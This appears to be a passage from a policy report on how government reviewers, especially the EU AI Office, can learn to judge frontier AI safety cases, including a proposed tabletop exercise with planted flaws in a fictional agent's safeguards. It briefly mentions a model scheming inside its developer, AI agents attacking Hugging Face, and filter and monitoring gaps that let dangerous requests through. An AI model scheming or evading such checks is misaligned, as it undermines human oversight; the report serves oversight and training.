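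*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises most relevant to government reviewers, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. Between 15 and 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

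The officials could not assess FlowGPT's risks independently and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Shamir and colleagues list independent technical expertise among the priorities that emerged, and suggest using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. Ministers who had funded the developer also found it awkward to act against it. A reviewer in that government would find it similarly awkward to criticise the developer's safety case.

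Other government exercises have focused on responding to incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal AI exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours working through a simulated attack involving an AI system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise and says CISA planned to use the lessons from both in a guide to sharing information during AI security incidents. After a simulation in Washington in April 2025, the organisers doubted that current crisis plans could cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats (Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*).

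AISI has run exercises too. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions "multiple exercises and briefings" with national security partners and across government, but gives no scenarios or results. In March 2025, the Canadian government co-hosted a one-day discussion in Ottawa, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five possible futures for AI up to 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, concludes from the discussion that nobody should develop AGI until a legitimate and qualified process has found the risk tolerable. Such a process would require reviewers, but the participants did not practise that role.

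Two games put players in charge of building AI. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to develop powerful systems. Facilitators who looked back on 43 games reported that races tended to be destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding disaster. The other game comes from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which used roughly 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. On its *About Us* page, the nonprofit offers to run its exercise for other groups. Players in such games learn how competition tempts a company to release a model early. But the outcome is poor evidence of whether a player judged the situation well, because players choose their own moves and a game master often has to decide quickly what each move achieves.

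No published exercise appears to have had officials judge whether a written safety argument justified releasing a model. Most exercises start after something has gone wrong. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies are also preparing for that situation. Reviewers have to work earlier, when the only sign of trouble may be a poorly supported claim in the safety argument.

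### Whether exercises improve later performance

Organisers of AI exercises mostly report what players discussed and what those players wished they had. These reports are a reasonable way to find gaps in a government's plans, such as the lack of a crisis threshold in Europe, but they do not show that the players became better at judging evidence.

Evaluations of health emergency exercises often use questionnaires in which staff say how well prepared they feel, but these answers are weak evidence of skill. In 2006, David Davis and colleagues reviewed studies that compared doctors' assessments of their own competence with outside measurements. They found a weak, absent or inverse relationship in 13 of 20 comparisons. Reviewers who feel more confident after an exercise may therefore be no better at the job, and if they have become more confident without becoming more skilled, they are probably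 worse at it than before.

The evidence for debriefs is stronger. In 2013 the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined results from 46 groups, with 2,136 participants, and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with no debrief. The studies covered many kinds of work, so the figure may not apply to reading safety cases. The finding is still a good reason to spend a long time on the debrief, which organisers are tempted to shorten when earlier parts overrun.

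The US Navy's Topgun school is a famous example of practice improving real performance. Early in the Vietnam War, Navy pilots shot down about two enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. In 1969 the Navy opened the school, where pilots fought instructors who imitated enemy tactics, then reviewed each fight in detail. When air combat resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12 to 1, while the Air Force's stayed near 2 to 1. There were few fights and the two services flew different missions, so the school may not account for all of the improvement.

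Topgun pilots practised by flying, but reviewers can practise in a meeting room, because their work is reading documents, questioning people and writing a verdict. A tabletop exercise in which they do these things with a detailed safety case would be close to the job. They would learn much less from an exercise in which they only discussed what reviewers ought to do.

Even a good exercise achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. In July 2004 officials in Louisiana worked through a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before agencies had finished the plans that the exercise was meant to produce, and the response was disastrous. The organizers of an exercise for AI reviewers should assign each problem it uncovers to a named person and check a few months later whether that person has fixed it.

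### A one-day exercise for reviewers

A fictional company called Larkspur wants to release an AI agent, Heron, that can write and run code. Heron is capable of serious hacking, so Larkspur's safety case relies on safeguards. A filter blocks dangerous requests, and staff monitor accounts for misuse. The organisers tell the reviewers in advance that no more than 1% of dangerous requests may succeed, so that the exercise doesn't turn into an argument about how much risk society should accept.

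Twenty-four trainees work in six teams of four. Each team receives the 12-page safety case and can ask for company records. Actors who know AI well play two Larkspur employees. The organisers have planted five flaws:

- **Two safeguards that do not work together.** The case says that the filter misses 2% of dangerous requests and the monitoring misses 5%, so both miss only 0.1%. But staff monitor only conversations that the filter has flagged. They never see the 2% that it misses, so the true figure is at least 2%, double the limit.
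- **A safeguard that does not exist.** The case mentions an emergency switch for withdrawing Heron. An engineer will admit, if asked when it was last tested, that nobody has built it.
- **A figure that contradicts the records.** Larkspur says it suspends abusive accounts within an hour. Its log shows an average of nine hours.
- **Irrelevant evidence.** Larkspur tested the filter on questions typed into a chat window, but Heron can also receive instructions from files and websites.
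- **A gap in the scope.** The contract for business customers lets them turn the filter off.

A reviewer can find the first flaw by reading closely, but must ask a good question to get the engineer's admission. The safety case also contains a few sound passages that look suspicious, so that organisers can count false alarms.

Three randomly chosen teams receive a version in which Larkspur has fixed all five flaws, and no team knows which version it has. Without the fixed version, trainees would quickly learn that the right answer is always "no".

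| Time | What happens | What the organisers record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Teams learn the 1% limit and that they can advise but not block the release | Nothing yet |
| 9:30 | Each trainee reads the safety case alone | Individual lists of flaws |
| 11:00 | Teams compare lists, request up to six records and question the two employees | Questions asked, flaws added and flaws dropped |
| 13:30 | Teams write a draft verdict | The verdict and the team's confidence in Larkspur's main claim |
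| 14:15 | A new test result arrives | The revised confidence and the reasons for it |
| 14:45 | Larkspur's chief executive telephones | Any objection the team withdraws or softens |
| 15:30 | A minister wants a yes or no | The minister's written note of the answer |
| 16:00 | Organisers reveal the flaws and hold the debrief | What each trainee would do differently |

At 14:15, government testers report that they got dangerous help from Heron in three of 40 attempts. If only 0.1% of attempts succeeded, as Larkspur claims, a result this bad would happen about once in 100,000 such tests. If 2% succeeded, it would happen about once in 20 tests. A team that had noticed the monitoring flaw should therefore be less surprised than one that had accepted Larkspur's figure.

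The testers will disclose only if asked that they used last month's filter, which Larkspur has since replaced. A good team will not treat the result as a measurement of the new filter or accept Larkspur's assurance that the new one is better. In the sound version, the records include a retest of the new filter with no successes in 300 attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of just under 1%. Teams given this version should conclude that Larkspur's argument holds.

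Organisers should score whether a team asked about the filter and changed its confidence in the right direction. They should not require an exact number, because reasonable people could differ about how similar the two filters are. Before each new event, teams should also write down what would change their minds, so that players can't decide afterwards that they had expected the news. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes this for a tabletop exercise on online manipulation, along with stating a confidence level at each stage.

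On the call, the chief executive says Larkspur will launch at nine the next morning because a competitor is about to release a similar model, and promises to fix any problems afterwards. None of this is evidence about Heron. The team may reconsider how it words an objection, but if it changes "the monitoring argument fails" to "the monitoring argument could be clearer", the organisers count that as giving in to pressure. A real developer could apply the same pressure near the end of the American 30-day window.

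The minister cannot stop the launch either, and wants to know whether to ask Larkspur to wait. Trainees can give a definite answer about the argument, though the uncertain evidence may tempt them to refuse a yes-or-no question. A team with the flawed version could say no, Larkspur has not shown that Heron meets the limit, because nobody monitors the requests its filter misses. If the minister then asks whether Heron is dangerous, the team should say that it doesn't know, and name the tests that would help settle the question. The minister decides whether to ask for a delay. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly recommend separating technical estimates of risk from political decisions about how much risk to accept.

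The minister writes down what the team said, and the organisers compare this note with the team's report. If the minister wrote "the experts think it's dangerous", the team has failed to communicate, even if everything it said was accurate.

The trainees' individual lists of flaws provide the most useful score. Organisers should count the planted flaws in these lists by type, and can use the share found to estimate how many unintended flaws the trainees missed. Comparing the lists with the team's report also shows which flaws one person found but the group dropped, as happened in the review of DeepMind's safety case.

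The teams' verdicts are much weaker evidence. If six teams decided by coin toss, all six would be right 1.6% of the time and at least five would be right 11% of the time. Five correct verdicts out of six are therefore not enough to show that the teams can tell a sound case from a flawed one. Organisers should avoid adding the scores together, because a team that handled the minister very well could get a high total without finding any of the flaws.

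To find out whether the exercise trains people, organisers would have to retest them on a different safety case six months later, as in the BMJ trial. They could also test whether the role-play helps by giving half the trainees the full exercise while the others spend the day reviewing the same documents and discussing the answers, with no telephone call or minister. If both groups found equally many flaws six months later, the role-play would have added nothing to their ability to find them, though it might still help people to resist pressure.

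Preparing the first safety case would take far longer than running the one-day exercise. Later runs should take less work, because organisers only need to adjust the details once a scenario works, according to *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026). The paper also finds AI useful for speeding up preparation, but not for deciding what an exercise should achieve or how difficult it should be. Organisers could first try the safety case on a few experienced reviewers, and make it harder if they all find every flaw within an hour.

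### Scenarios that teach the designer's assumptions

The designers of an exercise decide what can go wrong in it, and players may come away believing that those failures are typical. In the RAND games, players facing a cyberattack asked for tougher infrastructure, and players facing a pandemic asked for disease surveillance. The scenarios made these requests almost inevitable, though both may be sensible. The designers of the cyberattack game also chose to emphasise the risk of losing control of AI, so it is no surprise that players worried about it.

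Governments have based national emergency planning on too narrow a range of scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that 12 of the 15 scenarios American emergency planners used were about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities they thought the country needed. In Britain, pandemic influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and planners did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

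Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing scenarios systematically. Designers list the ways in which scenarios can differ, such as whether somebody causes the harm on purpose, and then write a scenario for every combination. For safety cases, a designer could vary whether the argument relies on the model's inability to cause harm or on safeguards, whether its main weakness is in the logic or the facts, and whether the company made an honest mistake or hid something. These three differences give eight scenarios, and trainees who worked through all of them would have less reason to expect any one kind of problem. The method makes the designer's choices visible, but it doesn't remove bias, because somebody still has to choose the differences.

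The list of planted flaws is another source of bias, since designers can plant only the flaws they know about. Trainees will sometimes find a serious problem that the designers introduced by accident, and scoring it as a false alarm would penalize the skill the exercise is meant to develop. An outside panel that doesn't know who raised each objection should judge the unexpected ones and add the valid ones to the answer key.

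Organisers can also mix invented cases with real ones, such as the two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report. The flaws in real documents were not planted for teaching, and their number is more realistic. Trainees who always find five flaws in a 12-page exercise may lose patience with a 100-page safety case that has only one.

Each group of trainees could write the safety case for the next group, hiding flaws in it that the group thinks its instructors would miss. The instructors should review the case before they learn what the flaws are.

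## The EU AI Office and the reports developers must file

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, so EU officials do not have to invent safety arguments or ask for volunteers. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty a year later.

### What developers have to send

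The duty covers models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could do serious damage across the EU, for example to public health or security. A model usually qualifies if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Developers of these models must also notify the Commission.

Most leading developers have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The two main documents they must send to the AI Office are a framework, which describes how the company manages risk in general, and a model report, which explains why the risk from a particular model is acceptable. Both must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks;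 and large-scale manipulation.

In the framework, the developer defines tiers (measurable levels of dangerous ability) for each of these risks and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also has to estimate when one of its models will first exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. AI Office staff could train as reviewers by writing down their own forecast for each developer before reading the company's, then seeing whose was closer.

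The developer must submit the model report by the time it releases the model in the EU, so reviewers may first see the argument on release day. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risk, but it can leave out the test results. Reviewers might therefore have the argument for up to three weeks before they see the test results. They could use that time to list the evidence each claim needs, then check the full report against the list.

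A company can also use a model internally for months before it releases it and has to file a report. The AI Office could therefore receive an argument like DeepMind's, about the danger of a model scheming inside the company, after much of that danger had passed.

### The model report compared with a safety case

A model report contains most of the parts of a safety case. The table compares them.

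| Part of a safety case | Closest part of the EU documents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Tiers or other criteria for acceptable risk, set out in the framework | The developer chooses the criteria and has to justify them |
| Scope | Model versions, expected uses, and assumptions about the software around the model | Little difference |
| Argument | A "detailed justification" for accepting the risk, including the safety margin | The justification can take any form, so links between claims and evidence may stay implicit |
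| Evidence | Test results and methods, comparisons with people, sample transcripts and outside evaluators' reports | The Code specifies the evidence in more detail than safety case guidance usually does |
| Defeaters | Uncertainties, the limits of safeguards, and conditions under which the justification would fail | The developer has to disclose doubts but need not answer each one |
| Maintenance | Updates after important changes or incidents, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Little difference |
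| Decision | An account of how the company decided to proceed | A safety case usually informs the decision without describing it |

The argument is the least clearly specified part of the report. A developer could fill 200 pages with test results, add two pages saying that they show the risk is acceptable, and leave the reviewer to work out why. The FDA had this problem with the first safety cases it received for infusion pumps. The AI Office could ask developers to state, for every important test, which claim it supports and how a dangerous model would have scored.

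The Code's rules on evidence are much better. Developers have to explain how they drew out the model's abilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If evaluators wrongly marked refusals as inability in 10% of the transcripts, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of these mistakes, and a reviewer would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and the Office should do so for important tests.

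Developers may redact their reports to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. They must also describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. A reviewer can use this information to estimate how long an inability argument will hold, which outsiders could not do from Google's public summaries.

### What a reviewer could accept, question or reject

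Suppose a model report says that the risk of losing control of the model is "moderate", and that this is acceptable because the model did not reach tier 3 in the company's tests.

- The reviewer should accept the word "moderate". The Code allows developers to estimate risk in words, so a reviewer who insists on a percentage has no support in the text.
- The reviewer should question the test result. The safety margin has to allow for evaluators who failed to bring out the model's full ability and for improvements after the test, so the reviewer can ask how large the margin is and why.
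- The reviewer should reject the report as incomplete if it gives no conditions under which the justification would fail, or if nobody could measure whether a model had reached tier 3.

Reviewers face a harder decision when the report is complete and the tests are good, but tier 3 is too high. The Code requires the developer to justify its tiers but does not specify how much risk is too much. It also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and a developer whose model passes the top tier could comply by adding a higher one. Reviewers should therefore read the change log that accompanies each new version of the framework and ask why any tier has moved.

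Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing the law against definitions that developers partly write themselves and that are hard to compare. Developers decide what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena says the law does not compel them to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The complaint about disclosure is slightly overstated for signatories, who must keep track of key decisions and give the AI Office that information on request. But reviewers have to know that a decision exists before they can ask about it, and a shared taxonomy would help with that.

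The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives detailed guidance on another part of the Code. It interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company and includes a checklist. A reviewer could check, for example, whether the executive who monitors risk also runs product development, which the Code discourages. Similar guidance on the justification for accepting a risk would be more useful to reviewers judging safety arguments.

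Rejecting a report does not stop a release, because the Code does not make developers wait for approval. The AI Office has to use its powers under the Act instead. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. Officials can demand documents and information, then evaluate the model themselves, then require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

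After several incidents involving AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a model because its developer's safety argument is weak would be drastic, since the model might still be safe. Reviewers will more often need to write a precise question and judge whether the answer is good enough.

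### The AI Office in late 2026

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the EU's AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. These later amendments did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models. But developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, so the AI Office may not yet have full documents for these models.

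The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Act still applies to developers who do not sign, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they should explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Reviewers will find these developers' documents harder to compare, but useful for learning to judge an argument that does not follow the standard outline.

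Published staff numbers for the AI Office vary. Before enforcement began, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Politis counted 71 people in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined. None of these figures shows how many people read model reports, or whether any of them have assessed safety cases in another industry.

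By a rough calculation, the unit seems too small to read everything closely. Suppose ten developers each file four new or updated reports a year. If each report took 78 working days to review, as DeepMind's safety case did for its outside reviewers, the 40 reports would need about 14 full-time reviewers. But DeepMind's safety case covered only one risk, and reviewing four risks in the same depth would take about 57 people, more than the whole unit. Updates should take less time than new reports, but the same staff also have to test models and deal with incidents.

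The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 temporary posts for 2027, subject to budget. Christoph cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the duties took effect, describes salaries far below those at AI companies, hiring that takes months and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. At least two members of the AI Office had moved to Britain's AISI that year.

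The AI Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, and the office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the office's lead scientific adviser and will support its work on testing.

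The European Commission has also invited bids for contracts to provide technical help with AI safety, including one for evaluating AI agents. Contractors who run tests will free up staff time, but permanent staff should still work out how the results bear on the developer's claims. If a contractor did both, the AI Office would have only a summary of the contractor's judgement.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

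The Commission did not send requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This saves time, but officials may be least likely to question the answers of the developers they know best. The AI Office could send every developer the same core questions, including those it speaks to regularly.

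### Whether the first year worked as practice

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had legal duties, but the AI Office could not penalise them for breaches. Buhl and colleagues had recommended a period like this, so the EU's experience is the best available test of whether such a period trains reviewers.

There is little public evidence on whether the AI Office's staff have learned what to ask developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office received information during the year and held "technical compliance dialogues" to help developers improve how they assess and reduce risk. It also built up the skills and structures it needed for enforcement and planned to keep using dialogues as its first tool. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found supervision that year "very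 cooperative" and thought the first formal requests showed that the office had "done its homework". Mätzler has no obvious reason to flatter the regulator, so this is some evidence that its staff had learned what to ask.

In its account, the Commission does not say how many model reports it received, who read them, how long each review took or whether officials sent any back. The reports are confidential, and developers have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Even if officials have reviewed dozens of reports well, outsiders cannot compare their objections with another team's, as they can with METR's, and developers cannot learn from mistakes that officials found in a competitor's report.

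The year may have been less useful than it could have been, for two reasons. The AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, so early reports may have been incomplete. The dialogues were also meant to improve developers' practices, and a reviewer who helps to fix an argument may find it hard to judge the result.

The AI Office can use the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which happened just before enforcement began, to check whether developers file the required reports. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". Benifei may not have known about any confidential report from OpenAI. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning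 that its model was involved. It must then submit a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Reviewers could compare that analysis with the developer's earlier documents and ask which claim was false and whether anyone at the AI Office had questioned it. The claim will look more suspicious than it did at the time, because everyone now knows what happened. To reduce this hindsight bias, the office could give new staff several old reports with the names removed, including some on models that had no incident. If the new staff questioned the false claim no more often than claims that held up, they would need more practice with that kind of argument.

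### California and New York

American states also require documents from frontier developers but make less provision for judging them. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue a developer for violations such as breaking its own framework, but no state body is responsible for deciding whether the framework's reasoning is sound.

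New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Developers will not need the office's approval to release a model. Its staff could still learn to review safety arguments if the state hires people who understand them, but a financial regulator starts with few such people.

A developer can use much of the same material for Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for instance, draws mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB-53. The main difference is that a Californian official who finds a weak inference in a published framework can write to the company, while an official in Brussels can demand the evidence behind it.

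### Whether a legal duty speeds up learning

Requiring developers to file reports should help reviewers learn because they would see weak reports as well as good ones, and a voluntary pilot may not include the weak ones. Officials can also require developers to answer questions, and developers who mislead them risk a fine. Voluntary access can disappear quickly, as it did in September 2026, when AISI went 17 days without new models.

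But a duty does not guarantee that a government will hire enough people. By August 2025, AISI had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, even though it had no law to enforce, according to Transformer. The AI Office had more than 125 staff for all its work on AI, which covered over 100 responsibilities. AISI also started with more than twice the AI Office's budget and could hire people of almost any nationality. This suggests that pay, hiring rules and political support affect how fast a team grows at least as much as legal powers do.

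The case against an early duty is that unskilled reviewers may approve weak arguments, and their mistakes may then become the standard. This could happen under the Code, which lets a developer skip some duties if it shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model can qualify as a reference if its developer has completed its own risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a model report. This condition does not require the office to have agreed with the report.

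A weak argument that nobody challenged in 2026 could therefore support the next model in 2027. Samwald and colleagues include some protection, because a model cannot serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but somebody has to notice those grounds. The AI Office could reply to each report with a short letter in which it lists the parts its staff did and did not examine and states that receiving the report does not mean accepting its conclusion. It could also give priority to reports on models that developers intend to use as references, since a mistake in one of those reports would affect several later decisions.

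Christoph also points out that the Commission opened its first cases under its rules for large online platforms within months of those rules taking effect, but its team included people with years of experience in competition law. No regulator can hire people with years of experience in reviewing frontier AI safety arguments, because the field is too new. The AI Office will therefore make some poor decisions whatever it does, so it should make its decisions easy to reverse. It could set an expiry date for each conclusion about a model and have a second reviewer reassess the report before that date, without seeing the first verdict.

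Waiting until reviewers are ready is also risky, because they may never become ready without real documents to read. The EU's decision to impose duties a year before any penalties was a sensible compromise. It would have been more useful if the AI Office had published even an anonymous list of the most common faults in the reports it received, as ONR did for nuclear safety cases. The Office could still do this without revealing any company's secrets, and reviewers in other countries could use the list to train.
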